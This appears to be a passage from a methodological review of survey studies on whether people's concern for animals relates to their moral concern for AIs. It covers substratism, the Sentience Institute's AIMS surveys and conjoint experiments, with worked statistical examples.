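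Science fiction fan identity is more informative than substratism because its items, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", do not mention how anyone should treat a machine. Techno-animism is a belief about what technology is, so it also overlaps less with the outcome. Both were associated with concern for AIs but not with a wider moral circle in general, as one would expect if concern for AIs has causes of its own. Two other possible causes, fear of losing jobs and safety (.06) and fear for human identity (.01), did not predict excluding AIs, although the measure of fear for human identity had a reliability of only .50.

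A single survey also can't show which came first. Years of reading about sympathetic robots might make people care about them, or people who already like the idea of a thinking machine might seek out books about them.

### Diet, donations and dominance

The survey did not include the Speciesism Scale or any other full measure of attitudes to animals, so it could not test whether people who reject speciesism care more about AIs. A few of its results provide indirect evidence.

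Pauketat and Anthis compared meat eaters with everyone who restricted animal products. Diet did not predict moral expansiveness, excluding AIs or attributing mind to future AIs. For exclusion, the 95% interval ran from 0.69 points lower among people with restricted diets (about two fifths of a standard deviation) to 0.32 points higher (about one fifth). The survey therefore makes a large difference unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

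Diet is also a crude measure of antispeciesism. Some people give up meat for their health, and others oppose factory farming but still eat chicken.

Yet in the same survey, diet was the strongest predictor of how much people donated. Participants gave an average of 29 cents. Of the five organisations they could choose from, Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund received the most. The others were the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Reducing Suffering. So diet did reflect some concern for animals, but this concern had no visible connection with attitudes to AIs.

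The results for donations were slightly different. People who gave more also excluded AIs a little less (r = −.15), supported AI rights policies a little more (.13) and valued future AIs' feelings a little more (.12). Pauketat and Anthis suggest on this basis that moral consideration may generalise from animals to AIs, or the other way round. But a correlation of −.15 means the two measures share about 2% of their variation, and donations did not correlate significantly with willingness to campaign for AI rights (.10) or with either measure of mind attribution. Generosity could also produce these correlations, because a kind person may give away more of her bonus and answer questions about robots more kindly.

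Social dominance orientation had a correlation of only .16 with substratism, whereas Caviola and colleagues had found a correlation of .42 with speciesism. It therefore shared under 3% of its variation with substratism, compared with nearly 18% with speciesism. Pauketat and Anthis take the low correlation as a possible sign that a preference for hierarchy and bias against AIs are psychologically separate. They also note that most of their participants scored low on social dominance orientation (the mean was 2.26 out of 7), and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken any correlation.

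### Chickens with refugees, robots with apple trees

The survey's best evidence on how people group animals and AIs comes from a factor analysis, which looks for sets of questions, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together across people. A question's loading shows how strongly it belongs to a factor. Pauketat and Anthis analysed 38 questions from eight of the outcome measures, leaving out donations, and settled on six factors.

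Three of the factors matter here. "Comfortable Expansion" is mostly concern for human groups, "Practical Consideration" covers fairness and rights for AIs, and "Novel Expansion" covers concern for unusual entities. Pauketat and Anthis highlight loadings of at least .35.

| Entity to place in the moral circle | Comfortable Expansion | Practical Consideration | Novel Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | .68 | .02 | .00 |
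| Murderer | .43 | .01 | −.03 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .09 | .26 |
| Chicken | .49 | .02 | .28 |
| Apple tree | .28 | −.06 | .46 |
| Robot | .13 | .37 | .35 |
| AI | .16 | .39 | .37 |

Participants who placed chickens near the centre of their moral circle also tended to place refugees, neighbours and charity workers there. Concern for robots and AIs was associated with support for AI rights and, oddly, with concern for apple trees. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that extending concern to AIs may differ from extending it to other nonhumans. The two still overlap somewhat, because chimpanzees and chickens also have small loadings on the Novel Expansion factor.

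The choice of questions probably exaggerated the split. Of the 38 questions, 28 were about AIs and only two were about animals, one on chickens and one on chimpanzees. Concern for robots could group with answers to many other questions about AIs, whereas concern for chickens could group with only one other animal question and mostly grouped with concern for humans. If Pauketat and Anthis had also asked about fairness and legal rights for chickens, an animal factor might well have appeared, and the analysis would have shown how closely it was related to the AI factors. The six-factor model also fitted only moderately well, scoring .88 on an index where researchers usually want at least .90.

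Moral expansiveness as a whole had only weak correlations with the other measures:

- .30 with support for AI rights policies
- −.26 with excluding AIs from fairness
- .25 with the worth of future AIs' feelings, and .24 with the worth of current AIs' feelings
- .24 with willingness to campaign for AI rights
- .17 with donations
- .16 with the mind attributed to future AIs, and .08 with the mind attributed to current AIs

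Fairness, campaigning and policy support, by comparison, correlated with one another at around .8 in absolute size.

Even these weak figures probably overstate the link between concern for AIs and a wide moral circle, because two of the 12 entities on the expansiveness measure were "robots" and "AI". A participant who moves both from outside the moral boundary to the inner circle gains six points, more than a standard deviation (4.78), even if her views on humans and animals stay the same.

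An unplanned comparison of generations is consistent with this split. On the seven-point exclusion scale, participants aged 18 to 25 averaged 4.85 and those aged 26 to 41 averaged 4.78, compared with 5.52 for those aged 42 to 57 and 5.68 for the oldest group. The generations did not differ significantly in overall moral expansiveness, so the younger participants seem to have been more open to AIs in particular, though the oldest group had only 22 members.

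### Meat and robot feelings on one scale

The measure of human-centric norms also combined animals and AIs in one score. Participants rated statements beginning "Most people who are important to me", with endings such as "eat meat" and "think that robots/AI cannot have feelings". If social circles that excluded animals from moral concern also tended to exclude AIs, the answers should have formed a consistent scale.

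The five original items had a reliability of only .46. Dropping one about human welfare raised it to .55, the highest value the researchers could reach by removing items. For the remaining four items, that implies an average correlation of about .23, compared with about .57 for the Substratism Scale, which had a reliability of .89 in the same survey.

The low reliability makes the measure's coefficient of .15 for excluding AIs almost impossible to interpret. Perhaps people whose friends put humans first in every respect are less inclined to extend fairness to machines. Or the item on robot feelings may explain the whole result, and the meat item may add only noise. The low reliability is also not good evidence that speciesism and substratism are unrelated, because the items are about other people, and almost everyone, including people who care a lot about animals, knows mostly meat eaters.

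Some of the results may also be specific to the people who took part. They were young (34 on average) and leaned liberal, with a mean of 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). They also answered before the release of ChatGPT, when on average they used AIs or came across them in the media only a few times a year. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) used a nationally representative sample of 1,232 US adults at the end of 2021, and this time also asked participants about their concern for animals.

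## What a correlation between two attitudes can show

In their survey of what predicts concern for AIs, Pauketat and Anthis found a correlation of .16 between social dominance orientation and substratism. If scores on both measures were roughly bell-shaped, about 55% of the people in the upper half on social dominance orientation would also be in the upper half on substratism, compared with 45% of the people in the lower half. Caviola et al. (2018) found a correlation of .42 between social dominance orientation and speciesism, for which the figures would be 64% and 36%.

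A correlation of .16 with substratism means a shared variation of 2.6% (.16 squared). The 95% interval for this correlation, based on 283 participants, runs from about .04 to .27. The interval for the correlation with speciesism, based on 242 participants, runs from about .31 to .52. So the correlation with substratism is probably above zero, but clearly weaker than the one with speciesism. Pauketat and Anthis report a p-value of .022, meaning that if the true correlation were zero, about 2% of samples would show one at least this strong by chance. The usual formula gives .007, so they may have adjusted for multiple tests. A low p-value is evidence that a correlation exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the correlation is.

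### Noisy measures and narrow samples

Random error in people's answers weakens correlations, because noise in one measure has no connection with anything in the other. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Those were .84 for social dominance orientation and .89 for substratism:

.16 / √(.84 × .89) ≈ .19

Measurement error therefore doesn't explain why the correlation is so weak. If the Substratism Scale's reliability had been only .50, the corrected correlation would have been .25. However, the correction only accounts for inconsistent answers. Someone who scores high on substratism because she believes that machines feel nothing may answer very consistently, so correcting for reliability can't show that the scale has measured the wrong thing.

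Correlations are also weaker in a sample whose scores vary little. This sample included few strong supporters of hierarchy, and its scores on social dominance orientation had a standard deviation of 1.27. If, hypothetically, the standard deviation in the general public were 1.9 and the correlation there were .40, the correlation in a sample as narrow as this one would be about .28.

A more varied sample might have produced a correlation of .20 or .25, but probably not .42. By the same formula, a correlation of .42 would shrink to .16 only if the standard deviation in the public were about 3.6. On a scale from 1 to 7, it can't exceed 3, and it reaches 3 only when half the people score 1 and the other half score 7. But the formula assumes a straight-line relationship. If substratism rises only among people who strongly favour hierarchy, a liberal sample could miss most of the effect.

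A survey that recruited mostly vegans would include hardly anyone with a high speciesism score, so it might find no link between speciesism and concern for AIs even if a moderate link existed in the population.

### When everyone ranks the pig above the robot

In the table below, which uses invented data, four people rate their concern for a human, a pig and a robot from 0 to 100. The three robot columns show alternative sets of ratings. In each set, everyone rates the human above the pig and the pig above the robot, and the robot's average rating is 15.

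| Respondent | Human | Pig | Robot, case 1 | Robot, case 2 | Robot, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 90 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Carla | 70 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Dev | 70 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| r between pig and robot ratings | | | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| r between human–pig and human–robot gaps | | | 1 | .80 | .60 |

As in the earlier invented example, the same averages and rankings fit a positive correlation, no correlation or a negative one.

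The last row shows a problem with scales that compare other beings with humans, with items such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans". It correlates the gap between each person's ratings of the human and the pig with the gap between their ratings of the human and the robot. These gaps correlate at .60 even in case 3, where the people who care more about pigs care less about robots. Ana and Ben rate the human very highly, which widens both gaps for each of them.

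The effect is this large because the four people disagree more about the human than about the pig or the robot. If the three ratings varied independently and by the same amount, the gaps would correlate at .50. If the human ratings had half the standard deviation of the other two, the correlation would be .20.

It is debatable whether this is an error. Someone who thinks humans are uniquely valuable has a reason to exclude both pigs and robots, so the overlap may reflect a real common cause. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the gaps in case 3 that concern for pigs goes with concern for robots. Asking about each being separately avoids this problem but introduces a smaller one, because some people give high ratings to everything.

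### Matching items and the habit of agreeing

The first Substratism Scale copies the wording of the Speciesism Scale closely, and similar items tend to correlate for reasons other than the attitude they are meant to measure. Caviola et al. found this when they tested ten candidate items for their scale. A model in which general speciesism accounted for all the correlations between items scored .88 on a fit index, below the .93 they required. Four pairs of items correlated more strongly than the model predicted: two items about entertainment (circuses and hunting for sport), two about research, two about rights and two very abstract ones. After the researchers dropped one item from each pair, the index rose to .98.

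When one scale is copied from another, each item has a similarly worded match in the other scale. Two six-item scales have 36 pairs of items between them, six of which match. Suppose people's attitudes alone would make every pair correlate at .10, but similar wording raises the six matching pairs to .40. The total scores would then correlate at .23 instead of .15, assuming reliabilities of .86 and .92, which the two scales had in the perspective-taking experiments. Researchers can check for this effect by leaving out the matching pairs and seeing how much the correlation falls.

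Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. On both scales, agreement raises the score on five items and lowers it on the sixth, so this habit raises both scores. In a hypothetical sample, attitudes to animals and AIs are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1.25. Half the participants answer every item one point higher than they mean, and the other half one point lower. This moves both of a person's scores by two thirds of a point in the same direction, and the scores correlate at .22. If the answers shifted by only half a point, the correlation would be .07.

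A scale with equal numbers of regular and reversed items cancels these shifts. Pauketat and Anthis measured social dominance orientation with two of each, so a habit of agreeing is unlikely to have inflated their correlation of .16.

A habit of agreeing with survey questions may have affected another part of Pauketat and Anthis's survey. They asked participants whether they would campaign for AI rights and whether they would campaign to protect people from harmful robots. They expected supporters of the first to reject the second, but people who were willing to do one were generally more willing to do the other. Pauketat and Anthis suspected that the wording had confused participants, and they dropped the three items about protecting people. But a habit of agreeing, or a general willingness to sign petitions, would produce the same result.

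### Holding mind attribution fixed

A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would be related among people who had the same score on a third. Take three invented correlations:

- .30 between antispeciesism and concern for AIs
- .30 between antispeciesism and mind attribution
- .60 between mind attribution and concern for AIs

Pauketat and Anthis found that the more mind people attributed to future AIs, the more they supported AI rights policies (a correlation of .60) and the more willing they were to campaign for AI rights (.53).

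If mind attribution were the only link between antispeciesism and concern for AIs, they should correlate at .30 × .60, or .18. The actual figure is .12 higher. To get the partial correlation, divide this excess by a number that reflects how much of the variation in each measure mind attribution leaves unexplained:

(.30 − .18) / √((1 − .30²) × (1 − .60²)) = .12 / .76 ≈ .16

So about half of the original correlation remains. (It is a coincidence that this is also the correlation between social dominance orientation and substratism.)

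The same arithmetic explains why the correlation between speciesism and racism fell from .32 to .01 when Caviola et al. controlled for social dominance orientation. Social dominance orientation correlated at .42 with speciesism, and the drop implies that it correlated at about .75 with racism. Multiplying these two correlations gives about .32, which leaves almost none of the original correlation unexplained.

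A noisy measure of mind attribution makes the partial correlation look too large, because controlling for the score doesn't fully control for the attitude. In the invented example, correcting for the noise would lower the partial correlation from .16 to .13 if the measure's reliability were .86, and to .07 if it were .70. A small partial correlation is therefore poor evidence of a second link.

A partial correlation also can't show how rejecting speciesism, mind attribution and concern for AIs influence one another. Perhaps people who reject speciesism start to wonder what else might have a mind, and become concerned about AIs because they come to think that some do. Mind attribution would then be a mediator between the two attitudes. Or perhaps some people have always attributed minds to many things, which led them both to reject speciesism and to care about AIs. Mind attribution would then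 be a common cause. Either way, mind attribution would contribute .18 to the correlation, and .16 would remain after controlling for it. But suppose a campaign persuaded more people to reject speciesism. If mind attribution is a mediator, the campaign should also raise concern for AIs by changing what people believe about minds, whereas if it is a common cause, there is no reason to expect this effect.

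Attitudes could also influence how much mind people see in AIs, as when people deny minds to animals they want to eat. Suppose antispeciesism and concern for AIs are unrelated, but each leads people to see more mind in AIs, with correlations of .30 and .60 respectively. Controlling for mind attribution would then produce a partial correlation of −.24 between the two attitudes. Among people who see the same amount of mind in AIs, those who reject speciesism would on average be less concerned about AIs, because their antispeciesism already accounts for some of the mind they see.

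To decide between these accounts, researchers need to run an experiment that changes people's beliefs about minds, or survey the same people several times to see which attitude changes first.

### What a single underlying prejudice requires

If one general tendency produces several prejudices, each prejudice has a loading that shows how strongly it depends on that tendency, and the correlation between any two prejudices is the product of their loadings. With invented loadings of .8 for racism, .7 for sexism, .5 for speciesism and .2 for substratism, the correlations would have to be:

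| | Racism | Sexism | Speciesism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | .56 | | |
| Speciesism | .40 | .35 | |
| Substratism | .16 | .14 | .10 |

In this model, substratism must correlate more strongly with racism than with speciesism, because racism depends more on the general tendency. If a survey found the first two figures in the bottom row but a correlation of .40 between speciesism and substratism, the model would not fit. Researchers would need to add a second factor, such as a bias against nonhumans. Speciesism and substratism would then share a basis that had little to do with prejudice against groups of people.

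However, a one-factor model could fit perfectly even if substratism had no connection with any other prejudice. Its loading would then be zero, so the size of the loading matters as well as the fit. In earlier research on prejudice between groups of people, the general factor explained 50 to 60% of the variation, which corresponds to a typical loading of between .7 and .8. A loading of .2 would mean that the factor explained only 4% of the variation in substratism.

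*Substratism* found that its eight-item scale had a single factor and that scores had weak or no correlations with other prejudices. The eight items therefore measure one attitude, which has little to do with racism or sexism.

In the earlier survey, a single factor did not explain moral concern well. Pauketat and Anthis analysed answers to 38 questions about minds, fairness, rights and moral circles, and the fit was .50 with one factor, compared with .88 with six. Sorting participants into three groups gave a clearer pattern, with 63 people showing more concern on almost every measure, 110 showing less and 110 in between. But most of the measures were about AIs, so the groups may differ mainly in their attitudes to AIs. The number of groups was also partly a matter of judgement, since two groups were best by one statistical criterion and eight by another.

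### Results that would count against each hypothesis

Each of the four hypotheses about how speciesism and substratism are connected can be reconciled with some results that seem to count against it, so the useful tests are the ones a hypothesis could fail.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it | Result it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised prejudice | In a varied sample, substratism is unrelated to racism, sexism and social dominance orientation | A weak correlation between speciesism and substratism |
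| Shared moral principle | People who think sentience is what matters, and who accept that a particular AI is sentient, care no more about it than others do | No link between antispeciesism and concern for present-day chatbots |
| Shared mind attribution | The link stays just as strong among people who accept that the animal and the AI feel equally much | A small remainder after controlling for a noisy measure of minds |
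| Separate causes | A clear link remains with differently worded measures and balanced items | A small correlation that habits of answering could produce |

Sample size limits how much a failed prediction can show. If a preference for hierarchy were the only connection between speciesism and substratism, the expected correlation between them would be just .07 (.42 × .16). A study would need about 1,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that. With 283 participants, a correlation below about .12 would not be statistically significant, so failing to find a significant correlation in a sample of that size would not refute the hypothesis. A correlation of .30, however, would be much too strong for hierarchy alone to explain.

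Separate causes for two attitudes are hard to establish because no study can show that a correlation is exactly zero. But if a survey of 1,232 people found a correlation of zero, a true correlation above about .06 would be unlikely.

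## Perceived minds and concern for animals and AIs in surveys, 2021–2025

Pauketat and colleagues used a sample of that size in their 2021 national survey, one of the few to ask the same people about both animals and AIs. It was the first survey in the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) series, which the institute repeats from time to time with a new national sample.

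The survey measures concern for animals, but not speciesism. Respondents rated how much they agreed that "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle" and that animal welfare is among the world's most important social issues. Someone could agree strongly with both statements and still believe that a human's pain matters more than a pig's equal pain, which is speciesism in Singer's sense. Respondents also rated the same two statements about AIs, along with two items from the first Substratism Scale. So the survey can show whether concern for animals correlates with concern for AIs, but not whether speciesism correlates with substratism.

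### The same people on animals and AIs

Pauketat and colleagues report that their indices of moral consideration, including those for animals and the environment, all correlated positively with each other, although in the same report they describe one of these indices, caution about developing sentient AI, as uncorrelated with moral consideration of sentient AIs. They read the positive correlations as a possible sign of spillover, in which concern for one kind of being leads to concern for another. However, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant in a sample this large. After weighting, the survey was about as precise as a simple random sample of 942 people, in which any correlation above about .06 is significant.

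Some of the correlation probably comes from the wording. Two of the six statements in the index for the treatment of sentient AIs are the AI versions of the animal statements. Agreeing with any statement in either index counts as more concern, so a habit of agreeing would raise both scores. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that this habit may have affected their results. Their index of concern for 11 specific kinds of AI is less exposed to this problem because respondents moved a slider instead of agreeing or disagreeing.

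By contrast, the scoring of "no opinion" answers would tend to weaken the correlation. The researchers counted these answers as the midpoint of the scale, and respondents gave them to about 17% of the statements on the treatment of AIs but only 4% of those on animals. Scoring so many people as neutral about AIs hides any differences between them.

The environment index helps test whether a shared moral principle explains why concern for animals goes with concern for AIs. People who care about all sentient beings have a reason to care about pigs and sentient AIs, but no direct reason to care about a glacier. If concern for the environment also goes with concern for AIs, something else must explain part of the link, perhaps a general readiness to call things morally important. However, many people who want to protect the environment are thinking of the animals that live in it.

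Being vegan predicted more moral consideration of AIs in regressions that also included other demographic variables, a clearer result for diet than in Pauketat and Anthis's smaller survey. Pauketat and colleagues count this as evidence for spillover, since vegans usually feel obligated to animals but not necessarily to machines. The earlier survey grouped vegans with everyone else who restricted animal products, which may have hidden an effect specific to vegans.

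But any national sample includes few vegans. If 2% of this one were vegan, the result would depend on about 25 people. Vegans may also differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to think through unusual moral questions. That would lead them to care about both chickens and AIs without one concern having caused the other.

### General generosity and particular favourites

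People's ratings of two beings can correlate only if people differ in something that affects both ratings. Jaeger and Wilks (2023) estimated how large such general differences are in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics in shaping the moral circle*. Their two studies had 836 participants from the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

Jaeger and Wilks divided the variation in moral concern into parts. Some of it comes from the beings, since almost everyone cares more about a child than about a beetle. Some comes from the participants, because certain people care more about everything. The rest of the variation they could explain comes from particular combinations of participant and being, as when someone cares unusually much about horses and unusually little about snakes. They found that these combinations explained as much variation as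 the beings or the participants did.

This puts a rough limit on how strongly concern for two different beings can correlate. If P is the variance due to people and C is the variance due to combinations, the average correlation across people between ratings of two beings is P / (P + C), which is .50 when P and C are equal. Random error in the answers would lower it. Ratings of similar beings, such as cats and dogs, presumably correlate more strongly than average, in which case ratings of dissimilar beings must correlate more weakly. Jaeger and Wilks's result is about moral concern in general, so applying it to pigs and robots is an extrapolation. But it suggests that a positive correlation between concern for the two would be unsurprising, and that a correlation of .60 or .70 would need a special explanation.

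### Who showed more concern for AIs

The 2021 regressions included several predictors that have no counterpart for animals. Owning a robotic or AI device had no significant effect on moral consideration of AIs, but exposure to AI narratives predicted five of its six indices. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that stories and information may shape opinion more than ownership does. Their exposure score is an odd basis for this conclusion because it averages how often respondents read or watch material about AIs with how often they interact with AIs. Frequent users of responsive devices could therefore score fairly high without reading fiction about robots.

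Techno-animism was again a good predictor. The survey measured it with two statements, including "Artificial beings contain a spirit". Anthropomorphism was a weaker and less consistent predictor, even though all four questions were about technology this time, such as whether the average computer has a mind of its own. So believing that machines have minds seems to predict moral concern less well than one would expect if that belief were the main cause.

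One result is hard to explain under any of the hypotheses. Respondents who thought the people important to them believed AIs cannot have feelings showed more moral concern for AIs and were more cautious about developing sentient AI. A habit of agreeing could explain the caution, which the survey measured with agree–disagree statements, but it does not explain the concern well, because respondents expressed that on sliders. Pauketat and colleagues decline to interpret the finding and note that it depends on a single question.

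### Small changes between 2021 and 2023

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) combines the first wave, from 2021, with two from 2023. One of the 2023 waves repeated the 2021 questions with 1,169 respondents, and the other had 1,099 respondents and mostly new questions. None of the 3,500 people across the three waves took part twice, so the series can show how national opinion changed but not whether a person who starts to see more mind in AIs also becomes more concerned about them.

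| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AIs can think analytically (0–100) | 62.7 | 67.1 |
| Current AIs are rational (0–100) | 51.4 | 53.8 |
| Current AIs experience emotions (0–100) | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Current AIs have feelings (0–100) | 33.7 | 36.5 |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 74.9% | 71.1% |
| Sentient AIs deserve to be in the moral circle | 48.3% | 44.6% |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37.2% | 37.7% |
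| AIs may be harmful to me personally | 50.7% | 58.7% |

The researchers' two published accounts of these changes differ. In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. Among the 11 kinds of AI, concern rose significantly only for animal-like companion robots. In the later paper, Anthis and colleagues reported significant increases in all four mental capacities and in concern for ten of the 11 kinds of AI.

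The more cautious account looks safer, at least for feelings and emotions. Perceived emotions rose by 2.5 points. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 1.3 for that difference and therefore a p-value of about .05, whereas the later paper reports a p-value below .001. The 4.4-point increase in analytical thinking is clear on either account.

People also became more worried about AIs. Pauketat and colleagues wonder whether attention to the risks could reduce support for AIs' interests, since agreement with several general statements about sentient AIs fell slightly, though not significantly. They fear that AIs could end up like farmed animals today, whose sentience people acknowledge without giving them much protection. In that case, people could attribute more mind to AIs for years without treating them much differently.

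In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) mentions that the institute collected another wave of data and a supplement in 2025, but the trend she presents there still covers 2021 to 2023.

### Telling people that an AI is sentient

Several statements appeared in both 2023 samples, but the repeat of the 2021 survey used the phrase "sentient robots/AIs", while the supplement left out the word "sentient". Anthis and colleagues compared the answers.

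| Statement | AIs in general | Sentient AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 60.7% | 76.4% |
| They deserve respect | 55.7% | 71.1% |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| They deserve to be included in the moral circle | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| Reprogramming them without their consent is wrong | 29.7% | 45.2% |
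| I support granting them legal rights | 26.8% | 37.7% |

The word "sentient" raised agreement by an average of about 12 percentage points across the ten statements compared. The effect was largest for physical damage (19 points) and smallest for campaigns against exploitation (3 points, which could be chance). The two samples answered at slightly different times, and the supplement had more questions about the dangers of AI, so this wasn't a true experiment. But the difference is large enough to suggest that sentience matters to people when they think about AIs.

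But over half of respondents with an opinion would leave even sentient AIs outside the moral circle. Taken at face value, they accept that a being can suffer and still exclude it, which would be substratism. Some may not have accepted that AIs could be sentient, though. In the same survey, 24% thought AIs never could be, and 38% were unsure. The survey also didn't define "moral circle", so a respondent who took it to mean her circle of friends could leave out a robot and still think it wrong to torture it.

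People were most supportive when a question mentioned suffering directly. Asked about a large language model that developed the capacity to suffer, 68% agreed that "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", while 50% agreed that people must respect its personhood. Anthis and colleagues describe similar results from a study by Lima and colleagues, whose participants opposed most of 11 possible rights for AIs, but not protection from cruel treatment. Many people similarly object to cruelty to animals but don't want cows to have rights.

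Some people also include AIs in the moral circle without thinking that they are sentient. Only 19% of respondents in 2023 believed that any existing AI was sentient, but 36% of those with an opinion in the supplement included AIs in general. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey's definition of AIs included future ones. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) gives the example of people who express concern when they watch videos of someone hitting a Boston Dynamics robot, perhaps without attributing much sentience to it.

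### Good judgement and a human-like body

In the 2023 AIMS survey, respondents rated how much moral concern they thought they should show for 11 kinds of AI, from 1 (less) to 5 (more). Exact digital copies of human brains scored highest at 3.43, followed by human-like companion robots at 3.34. Video game characters scored lowest at 2.46.

Digital copies of animals scored only 3.07. They would run on the same sort of hardware as the copies of human brains, so substratism can't explain why people care less about them. Respondents seem to have carried over the usual ranking of humans above animals, perhaps because they value humans more simply for being human, or because they expect a copied human to have a richer mental life than a copied mouse.

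Respondents distinguished much more sharply between AIs and animals than between different AIs. In the 2023 wave, the kind of AI accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings of concern, according to Pauketat and colleagues. Whether a statement was about sentient AIs, animals or the environment accounted for 25% of the variation in answers on the moral circle, and AIs scored lowest on average.

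Rankings of whole AIs don't show which features matter to people, because each AI combines several. A human-like companion robot has a face, but respondents probably also imagine that it talks, recognises emotions and behaves kindly. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), Ladak, Harris and Anthis separated these features with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between descriptions whose details vary at random. They tested 11 features with 1,163 participants.

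Each participant made 13 choices. A computer picked seven of the 11 features for each participant, then set those features at random for every AI described. One AI might have a human-like body, low intelligence and high autonomy, and the next might have no body and high intelligence. Because the settings are random, AIs with human-like bodies are on average as intelligent, cooperative and talkative as those without. If participants still favour them, the reason must be the body or something participants infer from it.

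The effects below are changes in the probability that participants would choose an AI, compared with an AI that had no body or lacked the feature entirely.

| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Moral judgement, to a great extent | .237 |
| Human-like physical body | .159 |
| Moral judgement, somewhat | .113 |
| Autonomy, to a great extent | .106 |
| Intelligence, to a great extent | .084 |
| Robot-like physical body | .066 |
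| Autonomy, somewhat | .062 |

A great capacity for moral judgement made participants about 24 percentage points more likely to favour an AI, nearly three times the effect of great intelligence. A human-like body added 16 points, compared with 7 for a robot-like one. Emotion expression also had one of the largest effects in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, another paper Ladak and Anthis worked on.

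The effect of moral judgement is hard to reconcile with the idea that people care about whatever can feel. Gray, Gray and Wegner's two dimensions of mind are agency and experience. Morality falls under agency, which had little to do with people's reluctance to harm a character. People don't generally spare animals such as pigs because of their moral judgement. With AIs, though, people may first want to know whether the thing is dangerous, because many expect AIs to do harm. They would then care more about an AI with good moral judgement partly because it seemed safe.

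Mind attribution might still explain the results, because participants saw only seven features of each AI and may have inferred others. Someone who reads that an AI can tell right from wrong might assume that it has an inner life and feels guilty when it does wrong. The conjoint design can separate the effects of the listed features from one another, but not from the effects of what readers infer from them. That would have required asking participants how much they thought each AI could feel, or stating it in the descriptions.

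### A robot puppy, a river and an ant

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* compares AIs with animals more directly. In 2024 or earlier, Ladak, Wilks, Loughnan and Anthis showed each of 975 US adults descriptions and pictures of 13 entities, drawn at random from 14 AIs and 12 other things. The AIs included ChatGPT, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, a self-driving Tesla, Meta's game-playing program Cicero and Jennie, a robotic companion puppy. Participants rated each entity's capacity for planning and self-control (agency) and for pain and pleasure (experience). They also rated how wrong it would be to harm it and how much moral concern it deserved. The average of the last two ratings is a measure of moral standing, which the paper calls moral patiency.

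| | Agency | Experience | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Moderate to very high | Very high | Very high |
| Animals | Moderate to high | Moderate to very high | High to very high |
| River | Very low | Very low | High |
| Corporation | High | Low | Moderate |
| AIs | Low to moderate | Very low to low | Low |
| Plate, rock, hard drive | Very low | Very low | Very low |

The AIs' agency scores overlapped with the animals'. Cicero scored 39 out of 100, about the same as a chicken. The AIs' experience scores were far below those of every animal, even the ant. They ranged from 5 for the Roomba to 17 for Jennie, and ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Moral standing followed roughly the same pattern as experience, with AI scores ranging from 18 for the Roomba to 36 for Jennie, all below the ant's.

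These ratings of experience are much lower than those in the AIMS survey, where respondents in 2023 gave large language models 33 out of 100 for experiencing emotions and 32 for having feelings. The wording may explain some of the gap, since "pain" may sound more bodily than "feelings". Most participants in the 26-entity study also rated some animals or humans, which may have made a chatbot seem lifeless by comparison, whereas AIMS respondents answered many questions about sentient AIs. The 26-entity study also excluded anyone who failed any of four attention checks, while AIMS had only one check, and careless answers on a slider tend to drift towards the middle. Given these differences, no single figure for how much feeling Americans attribute to AIs deserves much trust.

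The river is the hardest case for any theory that bases moral concern on perceived minds. Participants thought it had almost no mind, yet gave it more moral standing than any AI. They may have been thinking of the fish in it and the people who drink from it, in which case their concern wasn't for the river itself. Concern for machines could also be indirect, because wrecking a Tesla harms its owner. However, the researchers ran an additional analysis and concluded that concern for owners and developers was unlikely to explain the ratings of AIs.

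### How far minds explain the ratings

The researchers also estimated that, among the AIs, each extra point of perceived experience went with .43 more points of moral standing, and each extra point of perceived agency with .20 more. The model gives every participant and every entity its own baseline. So if one person thinks Siri can feel somewhat more than others do, and more than her usual ratings would suggest, she also tends to give Siri somewhat more moral standing. This is closer to evidence about individual differences than Gray and colleagues' correlations across 13 characters.

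Agency and experience together explained 18% of the variation in the AIs' moral standing, a sizeable share that still leaves much unexplained. For example, the moral standing of Jennie, a robot puppy, was 17.5 points higher than the Roomba's. Jennie's experience score was 12 points higher, which accounts for only about 5 of those points, at .43 points of moral standing per point of experience. Agency can't account for the rest, since Jennie had the lowest agency of all 14 AIs. Something else about a robot puppy makes people reluctant to harm it, perhaps its fur or its face. The four AIs with the highest moral standing all had physical bodies.

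Familiarity with AI was also associated with slightly more moral standing after the researchers controlled for perceived mind. Each step on the familiarity scale corresponded to 1.8 more points. This is small compared with the effect of perceived experience, but it again suggests that people's experience with the technology affects their concern in ways unrelated to animals.

A further model covered all 26 entities and allowed the relationship to differ between AIs and everything else. With A for agency and E for experience, it predicts the following moral standing out of 100:

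- for non-AIs, 32.5 + .13A + .43E
- for AIs, 14.8 + .25A + .52E

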